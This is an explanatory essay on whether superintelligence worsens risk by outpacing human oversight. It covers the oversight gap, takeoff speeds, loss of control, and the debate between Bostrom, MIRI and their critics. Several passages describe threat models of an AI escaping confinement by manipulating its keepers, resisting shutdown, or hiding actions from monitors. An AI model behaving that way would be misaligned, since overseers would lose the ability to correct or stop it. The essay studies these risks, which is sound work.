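# Does superintelligence make ethical problems and risks worse by outpacing human decision-making?

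## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess, or proves theorems no mathematician can, does not qualify unless it also outdoes people at nearly everything else that takes thought. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, but scientists have long worried about the prospect, partly because of how fast such a machine might act. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might react too slowly to stop a fast machine before it did damage. People catch ordinary mistakes, and argue over ordinary moral problems, because they have time to notice them. A machine that thinks faster, more or better than they do could take that time away, even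 if it is not malicious.

### Speed, volume and comprehension

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives hardware reasons for thinking this possible: digital components could run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains, according to the EA Forum topic entry *Collective superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the third form as at least as fast as a human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Such a system could do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice, however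 long they take, much as other animals cannot do algebra.

The reading guide compares this to baking. One baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Suppose a food inspector has to check the cakes. If the baker works very fast, a cake leaves the shop before she has finished tasting it. If there are thousands of cakes, she can taste any one of them but not all of them. If the baker uses an ingredient she has never encountered, she can spend a week on a single slice and still not know whether it is safe. A machine can outpace people in the same three ways: speed, volume, or difficulty of comprehension. These problems need different remedies. Making the baker wait would deal with speed, and hiring more inspectors would deal with volume, but neither would help with the unfamiliar ingredient.

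Bostrom's forms of superintelligence match the ways of outpacing only loosely. A fast system also produces more work per day, and a large enough collective may reach results that no one can follow as a whole. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others, so a society that had learned to cope with very fast machines might soon face the other forms too. According to the guide, ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person running at ten times the speed finds it ten times sooner. Similarly, extra human reviewers help a great deal with checking a thousand separate loan files but hardly at all with checking one decision due in the next second.

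### Decision capacity and the oversight gap

Decision capacity is how much people and their institutions can understand, judge and act on in a given time. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom wrote that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If he is right, human thought has also limited the pace of change, because somebody had to think of each new step before it could happen.

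Institutions are often slower than the people in them, as the reading guide points out, but they can prepare. A shop assistant can stop a thief at once because the company hired the assistant and worked out what assistants should do months or years before. Part of decision capacity therefore consists of rules, training and equipment prepared in advance, so a fast machine should outpace people most in situations nobody has prepared for.

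Oversight means understanding what a system does and using that understanding to control it. Both halves matter: a supervisor with a stop button and no idea when to press it is not overseeing anything. The account comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, who study what happens when AI takes over the work of AI research itself. They call the difference between the oversight that a process needs and the oversight it gets the oversight gap. Write D for the oversight needed, A for the oversight achieved, and C for the most that people could achieve with their present knowledge, staff and tools. The gap is D − A, and it splits into two parts:

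D − A = (D − C) + (C − A)

When the oversight needed (D) exceeds what people could provide (C), they could not close the gap D − C even if they tried, and it grows as AI outpaces human decision-making. The remaining gap, C − A, is oversight that people could provide but do not, which Chan and colleagues attribute to factors such as cost and negligence. If an accident happened because a company fired its reviewers to save money, it is weak evidence that machines have outpaced human judgement. In practice, the two gaps are hard to separate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, can keep a reviewer from objecting when she has the time and skill to do so, but the volume of output may be what wore her down. D also has no agreed value, because people weigh safety against cost differently. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at changes in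 the need for oversight and leaving its absolute level open.

Outpacing humans is not harmful in itself. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than anyone alive, but it creates almost no oversight gap, because a person can check the answer and a wrong one seldom matters much. Problems begin with systems that act, such as AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that agents can chain complex tasks together and so automate entire workflows. When people did this work, somebody looked at it as it passed from one worker to the next. When an agent does the whole job, that check is lost unless someone adds it back.

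### What "worse" means

The amplification claim is that harm becomes more likely, more severe, or harder to reverse the further a system outpaces the people responsible for it, assuming its flaws and its use stay the same.

The claim can mean that outpacing makes harm more likely, more severe, or harder to reverse, and evidence for one reading is not evidence for the others. Suppose a bank's lending program has a fault that counts against applicants from one district. If staff would have caught the fault in a slower program before any refusal went out, but miss it in this one, outpacing has made harm more likely. If staff would miss the fault at either speed, but the faster program refuses forty thousand people before the next audit instead of forty, the harm is more severe. The harm is harder to reverse if, by the time of the audit, other lenders have copied the refusals into their own records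 and the bank no longer employs anyone who can assess a loan by hand.

Standard definitions of risk cover only part of this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. They include reversibility in their account of "loss of control", which covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It adds that an unrecoverable loss of control need not end in extinction, and could instead leave people permanently in some bad but survivable condition. *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research's summary of its policy work, describes a report that compared definitions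 of loss of control from AI, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. Some definitions focused on losing reliable direction or oversight, others on having no clear way to recover. The report proposed its own grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is both severe and irreversible. Much of the writing on superintelligence concerns this extreme, but the amplification claim does not depend on it. The lending program would be a case of amplification, as would many less dramatic cases. Some ethical problems also can't be measured by the damage done. One concerns legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others. A machine might lack this right even if it makes good decisions about matters that people can no longer follow.

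### Misaligned machines and obedient ones

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims match what its makers or users intend. It can fail without anyone noticing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to the coin, but its behaviour looked correct until the coin moved.

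One version of the amplification claim assumes misalignment of this kind. A system pursues something its makers did not intend, and the people who would have caught the problem no longer can because the system outpaces them. Bengio and colleagues call the severe forms of this active loss of control. They think it would require three conditions at the same time: the system is able to undermine control, it has a propensity to do so, and it is deployed where it has the access and opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

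The other version does not require misalignment. Every system does what its user asks, but people still cannot keep up with everything the systems do in total. Bengio and colleagues call the end state passive loss of control, in which wide adoption undermines human control because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that suits this version. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail when there is too little time to react. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence can cause the loss. The definition's drawback is its breadth. Chin and colleagues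 accept that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a very long time. If so, superintelligence would differ from earlier causes mainly in degree, which is the kind of difference the amplification claim is about.

The two versions depend on different facts. A reliable method of alignment would remove most of the case for the misaligned version but barely weaken the case for the obedient one. An experiment in which a model hides its actions from a monitor is directly relevant to the misaligned version but hardly relevant to the obedient one.

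### What would count for and against

The ideal test would give the same flawed system to two identical organisations, keep the stakes the same, let the system far outpace the staff in only one of them, and compare the harm. The claim would gain support if harm was greater where the system outpaced the staff, and lose support if harm was the same or lower there.

Chan and colleagues list ways in which automating AI research might widen or narrow the oversight gap. It might widen because there are more experiments and more code to review per hour, results rest on unfamiliar mathematics, or researchers lose their feel for the work. It might narrow because more capable systems may make fewer errors, they leave extensive logs of what they did, and AI tools may help with the checking. Chan and colleagues compare this to high-level programming languages, which let people write far more complicated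 software than they could in machine-level code and still have it behave roughly as they meant.

Nobody can run the ideal test on a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and each kind falls short somewhere.

| Kind of evidence | Would support the claim | Would count against it | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and political theory | Reasons why responsibility or legitimacy fails once people cannot follow decisions | Reasons why people may delegate to a better judge and keep both | How often the problem would arise |
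| Mathematics | Proof that a limited overseer cannot check a stronger system | A procedure by which a weak checker can verify a strong system's answers | Whether real systems and real people fit the assumptions |
| Experiments on AI systems | Weak overseers miss more as the system they watch gets stronger | Scalable oversight (weaker overseers, often with AI help, supervising more capable systems) keeps errors level | Whether the pattern continues far above human ability |
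| Experiments on people | Supervisors miss more faults as pace, volume or difficulty rises | Trained supervisors with good tools hold their own | How people would fare against a system that no experimenter understands |
| Systems in use | Failures spread further or last longer where machines outrun staff | Faster automation brings fewer and smaller failures | How much of the harm came from neglect; what happens outside narrow tasks |
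| Forecasts and surveys | Informed people expect capability to outgrow oversight | They expect oversight to keep up | Whether they are right |

Two difficulties affect most of these rows. First, more capable systems tend to get more important jobs, so harm may grow because the stakes are higher and not because humans have fallen behind. Second, evidence from existing systems has to be extrapolated to superintelligence. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether and how present capabilities and propensities would scale to loss of control. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so the extrapolation is shorter but still necessary.

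### From sixteen articles to a field

Until recently there was little research to draw on. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) carried out a systematic review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, using fixed search rules that others can repeat. They defined artificial general intelligence as machines at or above the human level, which includes superintelligence. In August 2020 they searched three academic databases and found 136 records, 39 of them duplicates. After screening titles and abstracts they kept 17 articles, and 11 of these qualified on a full reading. The bibliographies of those 11 yielded five more, for a total of 16.

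Eight of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions. Five used modelling, such as fault trees (diagrams of how small failures combine into a large one) or a contest model of a race between developers. Two found existing risk-management standards and United Nations law inadequate. One was a survey of public opinion. Only three articles specified what the imagined machine would do. McLean and colleagues considered this a serious weakness because most risk assessment methods start from a description of the task. They sorted the risks into six categories, including escape from human control, unsafe goals and inadequate management. None of the six is specifically about harm caused by the pace of human decisions.

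The count of sixteen understates how much people had written, because the review left out books, conference papers and preprints. That excluded Bostrom's book and much of computer science, where researchers publish largely at conferences. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this. Still, the count is fair evidence that little had passed through journal review, and the share of philosophy in it shows that the subject rested far more on argument than on observation.

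The field has grown a great deal since. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for assessing loss-of-control risk. Researchers have been slower to agree on terms. In 2021, McLean and colleagues complained that researchers had no common vocabulary for the machines they were discussing. In July 2026, Chin and colleagues complained that even authors who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is.

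## The argument that risk grows when machines outpace people

Many people in the 1950s assumed that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that its makers can therefore change what it does at any time. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected both ideas. He granted that people might in principle understand anything a machine does, but argued that this might take them longer than the machine takes to finish the job, perhaps generations longer. They could then criticise the machine only after the harm was done. He compared the problem to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can see it and react.

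### Why an off switch is not enough

Wiener used a checkers program as his example of a machine that escaped its maker's control. The simplest game-playing programs of his day gave fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces on each side and how freely they could move, then played the move with the highest total score. Learning programs also stopped periodically to review past games and adjust the weights according to what had been associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat the person who had written it, although it could weigh only the factors its programmer had given it and played clumsily near the end of a game. Losing at checkers harms nobody, but the programmer could not foresee how the program would play after a day's practice, despite having written all of it.

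Wiener also imagined an automatic bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory did what he asked, and he could have switched it off at any time during those months if he had known that he should. Wiener likened this to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his own body. Ataxia can be as disabling as paralysis, and an owner who has an off switch but no timely information may similarly be no better off than one with no switch.

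Speed makes this worse. If a fault costs r per hour, and people take T hours to notice it, understand it and stop it, the loss is r × T. In a factory that runs s times as fast, the loss is s × r × T. If the bottle factory ran a thousand times faster, the owner would have to find out about the problem in under four and a half hours, instead of six months, to keep his loss the same. He could also keep his average losses the same by making such faults a thousand times rarer, but a single fault could still ruin him.

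Wiener's military example involves a greater danger than bankruptcy. He thought that armies might well use learning machines to decide when to fire in a "push-button war". Such a machine would have to train on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points but destroy the country. Wiener concluded that when an action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, people had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

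### Machines that design better machines

Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at the higher levels of reasoning for a long time, but others were less sure. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen.

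Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It would make Wiener's problem harder. The checkers programmer could study his program for as long as he liked, but people trying to understand a self-improving machine might still be working on one version when its successor took over.

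Good himself was hopeful, and he opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is demanding because people would depend on the machine for instructions on how to control it, and they would have to judge those instructions without being as clever as the machine.

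In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that a machine like Good's would not be docile, and would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and to set off a runaway "beyond any hope of control", possibly surprising the researchers who caused it. He reasoned that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads first. He thought machines that could run such trials much faster still would leave people about as far behind as people have left other animals.

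The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine such machines, or build rules into them, and examine the machines' results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being held in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. For each year a prisoner spends planning, the captors get about half a minute to think. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

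Vinge thought built-in rules would fail for a different reason, which was human competition. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than unrestricted ones, so people competing with each other would favour the unrestricted machines. He thought legal bans would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first. Wiener had been concerned with people who cannot keep up with machines, and Vinge added a reason why people who could slow the machines down might choose not to.

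He also doubted that speed was the main worry. He called a merely fast mind "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If a strongly superhuman mind differs from a human mind as a human mind differs from a dog's, more time would not much help the people confining it.

### Bostrom on takeoff and control

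In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom connected these ideas into a single long argument. Part of it concerns how much time people would have. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a later instalment of the reading group's guide to the book, Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence with a short equation. Write I for the system's intelligence, O for the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power"), and R for how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"):

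dI/dt = O / R

While people do the improving, optimization power grows only as fast as they can add staff, money and computers. Bostrom calls the point where the system begins to do most of the improving itself the crossover. After that, optimization power rises with the system's intelligence. If the two are proportional and recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, the doublings come faster. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show that an explosion will happen. That depends on how optimization power and recalcitrance behave in practice, and the guide counts Bostrom's case for a fast transition among the most controversial arguments in the book.

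Bostrom sorts the possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Over decades, a country can train experts, pass laws and amend the ones that fail. It can pass emergency measures over months, but if the transition takes a few hours, people can only use the plans and equipment they already have. Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

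Bostrom also explains why a machine far more intelligent than people would be dangerous. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* divides this argument into separate theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals, so a brilliant machine could pursue a worthless aim. The instrumental convergence thesis is that superintelligent systems with very different final goals would probably seek some of the same means, above all physical resources. Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. If these claims are right, a machine could destroy humanity without hostility, because it had other uses for what people need to live.

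People might try to prevent this by limiting the system's abilities or shaping its aims. Bostrom considers limits unreliable because a superintelligence would probably see ways of influencing the world that its keepers had missed. He therefore puts his hope in shaping its aims, which people would have to do successfully before the system surpassed them. Wiener also stressed getting the purpose right in advance. But his bottle factory does nothing to stop its owner from turning it off once he discovers the problem. A superintelligence would usually have a reason to resist being turned off, because it could not pursue its goal while off. Its overseers would have to deal with that resistance as well as their own slowness.

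### Two statements from 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied how to align superintelligence for about two decades, made an especially stark version of the argument in *The Problem*, published in February 2025. MIRI argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Its research leaders put the probability above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

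MIRI begins by observing that once computers can do a task, they usually soon do it far better than people. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and could outplay every human within three days. MIRI then argues that any machine able to complete long and difficult projects must keep working towards its goal when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish already does this on the board, adapting to every obstacle and always playing to win. For a superintelligence, people who tried to switch it off or change its goal would be obstacles too. This would matter less if developers could reliably choose the goal, but MIRI thinks they cannot, because modern training shapes what a system does without letting developers give it a particular aim or verify that it has that aim.

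Developers now correct their systems partly by having people rate the outputs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects this to fail once people can no longer understand a system's proposals or foresee their consequences. Developers also rely on learning from failures and trying again. MIRI argues that with superintelligence they would have to solve many problems on the "first critical try", because nobody can safely test the situation that matters most, in which the system has a real opportunity to take over.

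MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, completing about two hundred years of scientific work every week. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calculates the factor of 10,000 from the ten-million-fold speed advantage of digital components over neurons. It allows a thousand consecutive transistor operations to capture the effect of each neural spike, and so divides ten million by a thousand. This calculation compares components and does not establish how fast a complete artificial mind would think.

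In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that not everything depends on alignment. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, on the grounds that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Nuclear close calls happen more than once a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

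If people also thought and acted ten times faster, a century compressed into a decade would unfold the same way in less time. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people and institutions would speed up much less than technology. They compare this to a century of normal length in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As evidence that time matters, they cite Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations. He later wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course. This is only one participant's judgement of what might have happened.

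Institutions also cause delays, even in emergencies. During the COVID pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the delay may have been partly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

In a compressed century, people would face many difficult choices in quick succession, such as who may control superintelligence, how to restrain new weapons, what rights digital beings should have and who owns resources in space. Some would be hard to reverse. Societies usually learn to handle such matters by trial and error over several lifetimes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would be too slow. They also expect rapid progress to bring great benefits, and they do not claim it would be worse overall than ordinary progress. They expect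 superintelligent advisers to help with some of the decisions, though certain choices would come up before such advisers existed.

### A speed advantage in numbers

A system that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person would do about 42 days of thinking in one hour. If a legislature took three months to pass a law, the system would do 250 years of thinking in that time. The table gives the same conversions for MIRI's factor of 10,000 and for the factor of a million in Vinge's story of the prisoner.

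| Time that passes for people | Thinking time at 1,000 times human speed | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| One hour | 42 days | 14 months | 114 years |
| One week | 19 years | 190 years | 19,000 years |
| Three months | 250 years | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |

Writers on this subject sometimes overstate what such figures imply. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines someone whose mind runs at 10,000 times normal speed watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A cup dropped from one metre lands in a little under half a second, which would feel like an hour and a quarter to that person.

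The table covers only thinking. Experiments, deliveries and construction still take time, and MIRI points out that a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. But a fast thinker can plan around slow steps. Engineers cannot repeatedly test a space probe in space, so they plan carefully and run simulations first. MIRI expects a superintelligence to approach nearly everything this way, because every physical test would seem slow to it.

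Requiring the system to wait for human approval would stop it from acting at its own pace, but it could keep planning while it waited, as Vinge's prisoner does. If it worked 1,000 times faster than people, its users would also lose 42 days' worth of work for each hour of review, which would give them a strong reason to shorten the review or drop it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires a much smaller speedup, a tenfold increase in the pace of technological change. At that pace, a three-month legislative process would span as much change as two and a half years did before. Legislatures have coped with delays of that length, but this would be harder because many other urgent matters would arrive during the same three months.

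### The argument in five premises

These writers differ in their assumptions and in how much harm they expect, but most of their arguments can be reconstructed from the following premises.

1. Greater capability: machines will do important work faster, in greater volume or by less comprehensible means than people can follow.
2. Slower correction: people and institutions will not become correspondingly quicker at noticing, understanding and stopping errors.
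3. Imperfect aims or instructions: what the machines pursue will sometimes differ from what the people responsible for them really want.
4. High stakes: some of the machines will work where a serious error could do great damage.
5. Irreversibility: people will be unable to undo some of that damage by the time they catch up.

The conclusion is that the further machines outpace people, the more grave and lasting harm people should expect.

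Greater capability, slower correction and imperfect aims are already enough to support a modest version of the amplification claim, because errors will do more harm before anyone stops them. Even a machine that errs a tenth as often per task as a person will make a hundred times as many errors a day if it does a thousand times as many tasks. High stakes could turn such errors into disasters, and if the damage were irreversible, people could not recover and do better next time.

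| Version | Greater capability | Slower correction | Imperfect aims or instructions | High stakes | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's bottle factory | Yes | Yes | Yes, a badly chosen instruction | Only for the owner | No |
| Wiener's war machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, the wrong rule for winning | Yes | Yes |
| Vinge's prisoner | Yes | Yes | Yes, the prisoner wants to get out | Yes | Yes |
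| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Yes, because intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI | Yes | Yes | Yes, and very likely | Yes | Yes, through extinction |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Yes | Yes | No, hurried human choices are enough | Yes | Yes, for some choices |

Good is not in the table because he did not argue that the machine would be dangerous. His argument for an intelligence explosion supports the premise of greater machine capability, and later writers used it to reach much more pessimistic conclusions than his own.

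The premises support the claim that a wider gap in ability is riskier than a narrower one, but they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. To conclude that the chance of extinction is 90%, MIRI has to defend much stronger versions of them, namely that a superintelligence would almost certainly have the wrong goals and that its first serious failure would leave nobody to correct it. Someone could reject those stronger claims and still accept everything Wiener wrote about the bottle factory.

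MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does not depend on the AI having imperfect aims, so it belongs to the version of the amplification claim in which the AI is obedient. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people and how much easier it would make creating dangerous technologies. A perfectly obedient system could help a malicious user build a weapon, and the harm would then depend partly on whether anyone else could detect the plan and stop it in time. Nielsen thinks many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible.

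## Objections to the argument and the replies

Critics rarely reject all five premises, so it matters which one a critic attacks and how much of the argument survives without it.

### A superintelligence might also be wiser

Bostrom (2003) gave a good reason to doubt the premise of imperfect aims in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that if people can answer ethical questions by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence could answer them more accurately. People could ask it how they would judge an outcome if they had much more time to think, better memories and more intelligence. It could also work out what they meant by a badly worded instruction. In Wiener's example, the factory owner would not have lost his money if the factory had first worked out that he wanted profits rather than bottles.

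In 2003, Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible, partly because he expected it to reduce other dangers, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. Suppose that nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% risk of destroying humanity. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, and the total is 19%. The advantage of building superintelligence first would disappear if haste raised its risk to 19%.

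He did not think that skill at ethics would make a machine good. Its designers would choose its first goal, and it would have a reason to keep that goal, because switching to another would lead it to achieve less of the first. This would keep a friendly superintelligence friendly, but it would also prevent a machine with a worthless goal from reasoning its way to a better one.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, the kind humans have but at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept both claims but deny that together they imply an existential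 risk. People sometimes examine and change their goals, so a machine that exceeds people at nearly everything should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program with superhuman intelligence. People who fear such a program suppose it could realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. To think of these things, it has to look beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop there and not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

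Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a machine could consider adopting a new goal and still reject it. The machine needs a standard to decide whether the new goal is better, and that standard is its present goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would evaluate a switch to preserving ecosystems by whether it leads to more paperclips. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal. He also leaves open some questions about whether there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's goals.

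Häggström's reply works well for a machine with a single explicit goal. Bostrom attached the same condition to his own version and noted that people often have no identifiable top goal. Developers train today's models instead of writing goals into them, and it is unclear whether a superintelligence made that way would have one fixed standard for judging everything else. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, adds that the arguments for orthogonality show only that hostile goals are possible, though writers often treat them as showing that such goals are likely. Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore a reason to be less confident that a superintelligence would have bad goals, but only a weak reason to expect good ones. They themselves warn that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could cause very serious damage.

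The computer scientist Ernest Davis would rather not have a machine improve on human morality. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) calls understanding human ethics one of the easier problems in AI, and one that any machine good at manipulating people would have to solve anyway. He suggests choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine cannot influence them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He offers this only as a minimum standard that would rule out exterminating or enslaving people. Davis would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 1700 than with one that looked for a higher morality and might decide that humans deserve extermination.

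Davis was right that machines could learn what people consider moral. Current language models can explain in detail what most people would condemn. He saw no technical difficulty in getting a machine to follow a morality it understands, but developers still cannot reliably do this. His standard also gives little guidance on choices the dead never faced, such as what rights to give digital minds.

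### Leaving the other problems to an aligned superintelligence

One objection is that people should now work only on alignment and leave other problems to a superintelligence. If the superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and work on those problems will have been wasted. If it is aligned, it will solve them better than people could.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, investing more in manual searches for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon search far faster. But other problems will arrive before a superintelligence that could help with them. A head of government or of an AI company might use less advanced AI to seize complete control of a country, and would then also control any superintelligence that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise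 earlier than the danger of an AI takeover, because AI can more easily help people who already have some power than seize power by itself.

Some opportunities will also be gone by the time superintelligence arrives. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. The last significant international agreement on outer space has lasted almost 60 years with hardly any changes. New treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advisers might not speed this up much, because people would still have to agree. Political leaders usually serve for years, so those in office when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen well before anyone was thinking about it.

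Rivals may also lose their reason to bargain. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting them all. The average outcome is the same, but the guarantee avoids the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one country has won, it no longer faces that risk, so it loses this reason to share.

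Even when good advice exists, the people who need it may not get it. Procurement rules or worries about data privacy might keep officials from using the best systems. A politician might ask a superintelligent adviser only how to advance his own career. Developers will have decided beforehand whether the adviser helps him with that, and whether it flatters him or challenges his views.

How much these replies matter depends on the speed of the transition. If a system went from human level to superintelligence in a few hours, people would have hardly any time to use less advanced AI to seize a country, and nearly everything would depend on alignment. If the transition took decades, institutions could deal with many of the early problems in the ordinary way. The case against waiting is strongest for a transition of months or years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest postponing some choices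 until better advice is available. For example, countries could agree to temporarily ban sending probes to settle space beyond the solar system.

### Whether self-improvement can run away

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that there is too little evidence for Good's intelligence explosion, the most extreme form of the premise of greater capability. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

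Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence, dI/dt = O/R, shows how strong this assumption is. If the effort going into improvement (O) rises in proportion to intelligence, and the difficulty of improvement (R) falls in proportion to it, then for some constant k:

dI/dt = kI²

Under this equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. This is hyperbolic growth, and Bostrom's worked example grows in roughly this way. Thorstad compares hyperbolic growth with more familiar kinds of growth.

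| Pattern of growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Exponential, at 2% a year | Almost 350 years |
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic, in Bostrom's worked example | 17.9 months |

Rapid growth often stops. In 1960, when the world's population was growing very fast, one well-known model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and its growth has slowed.

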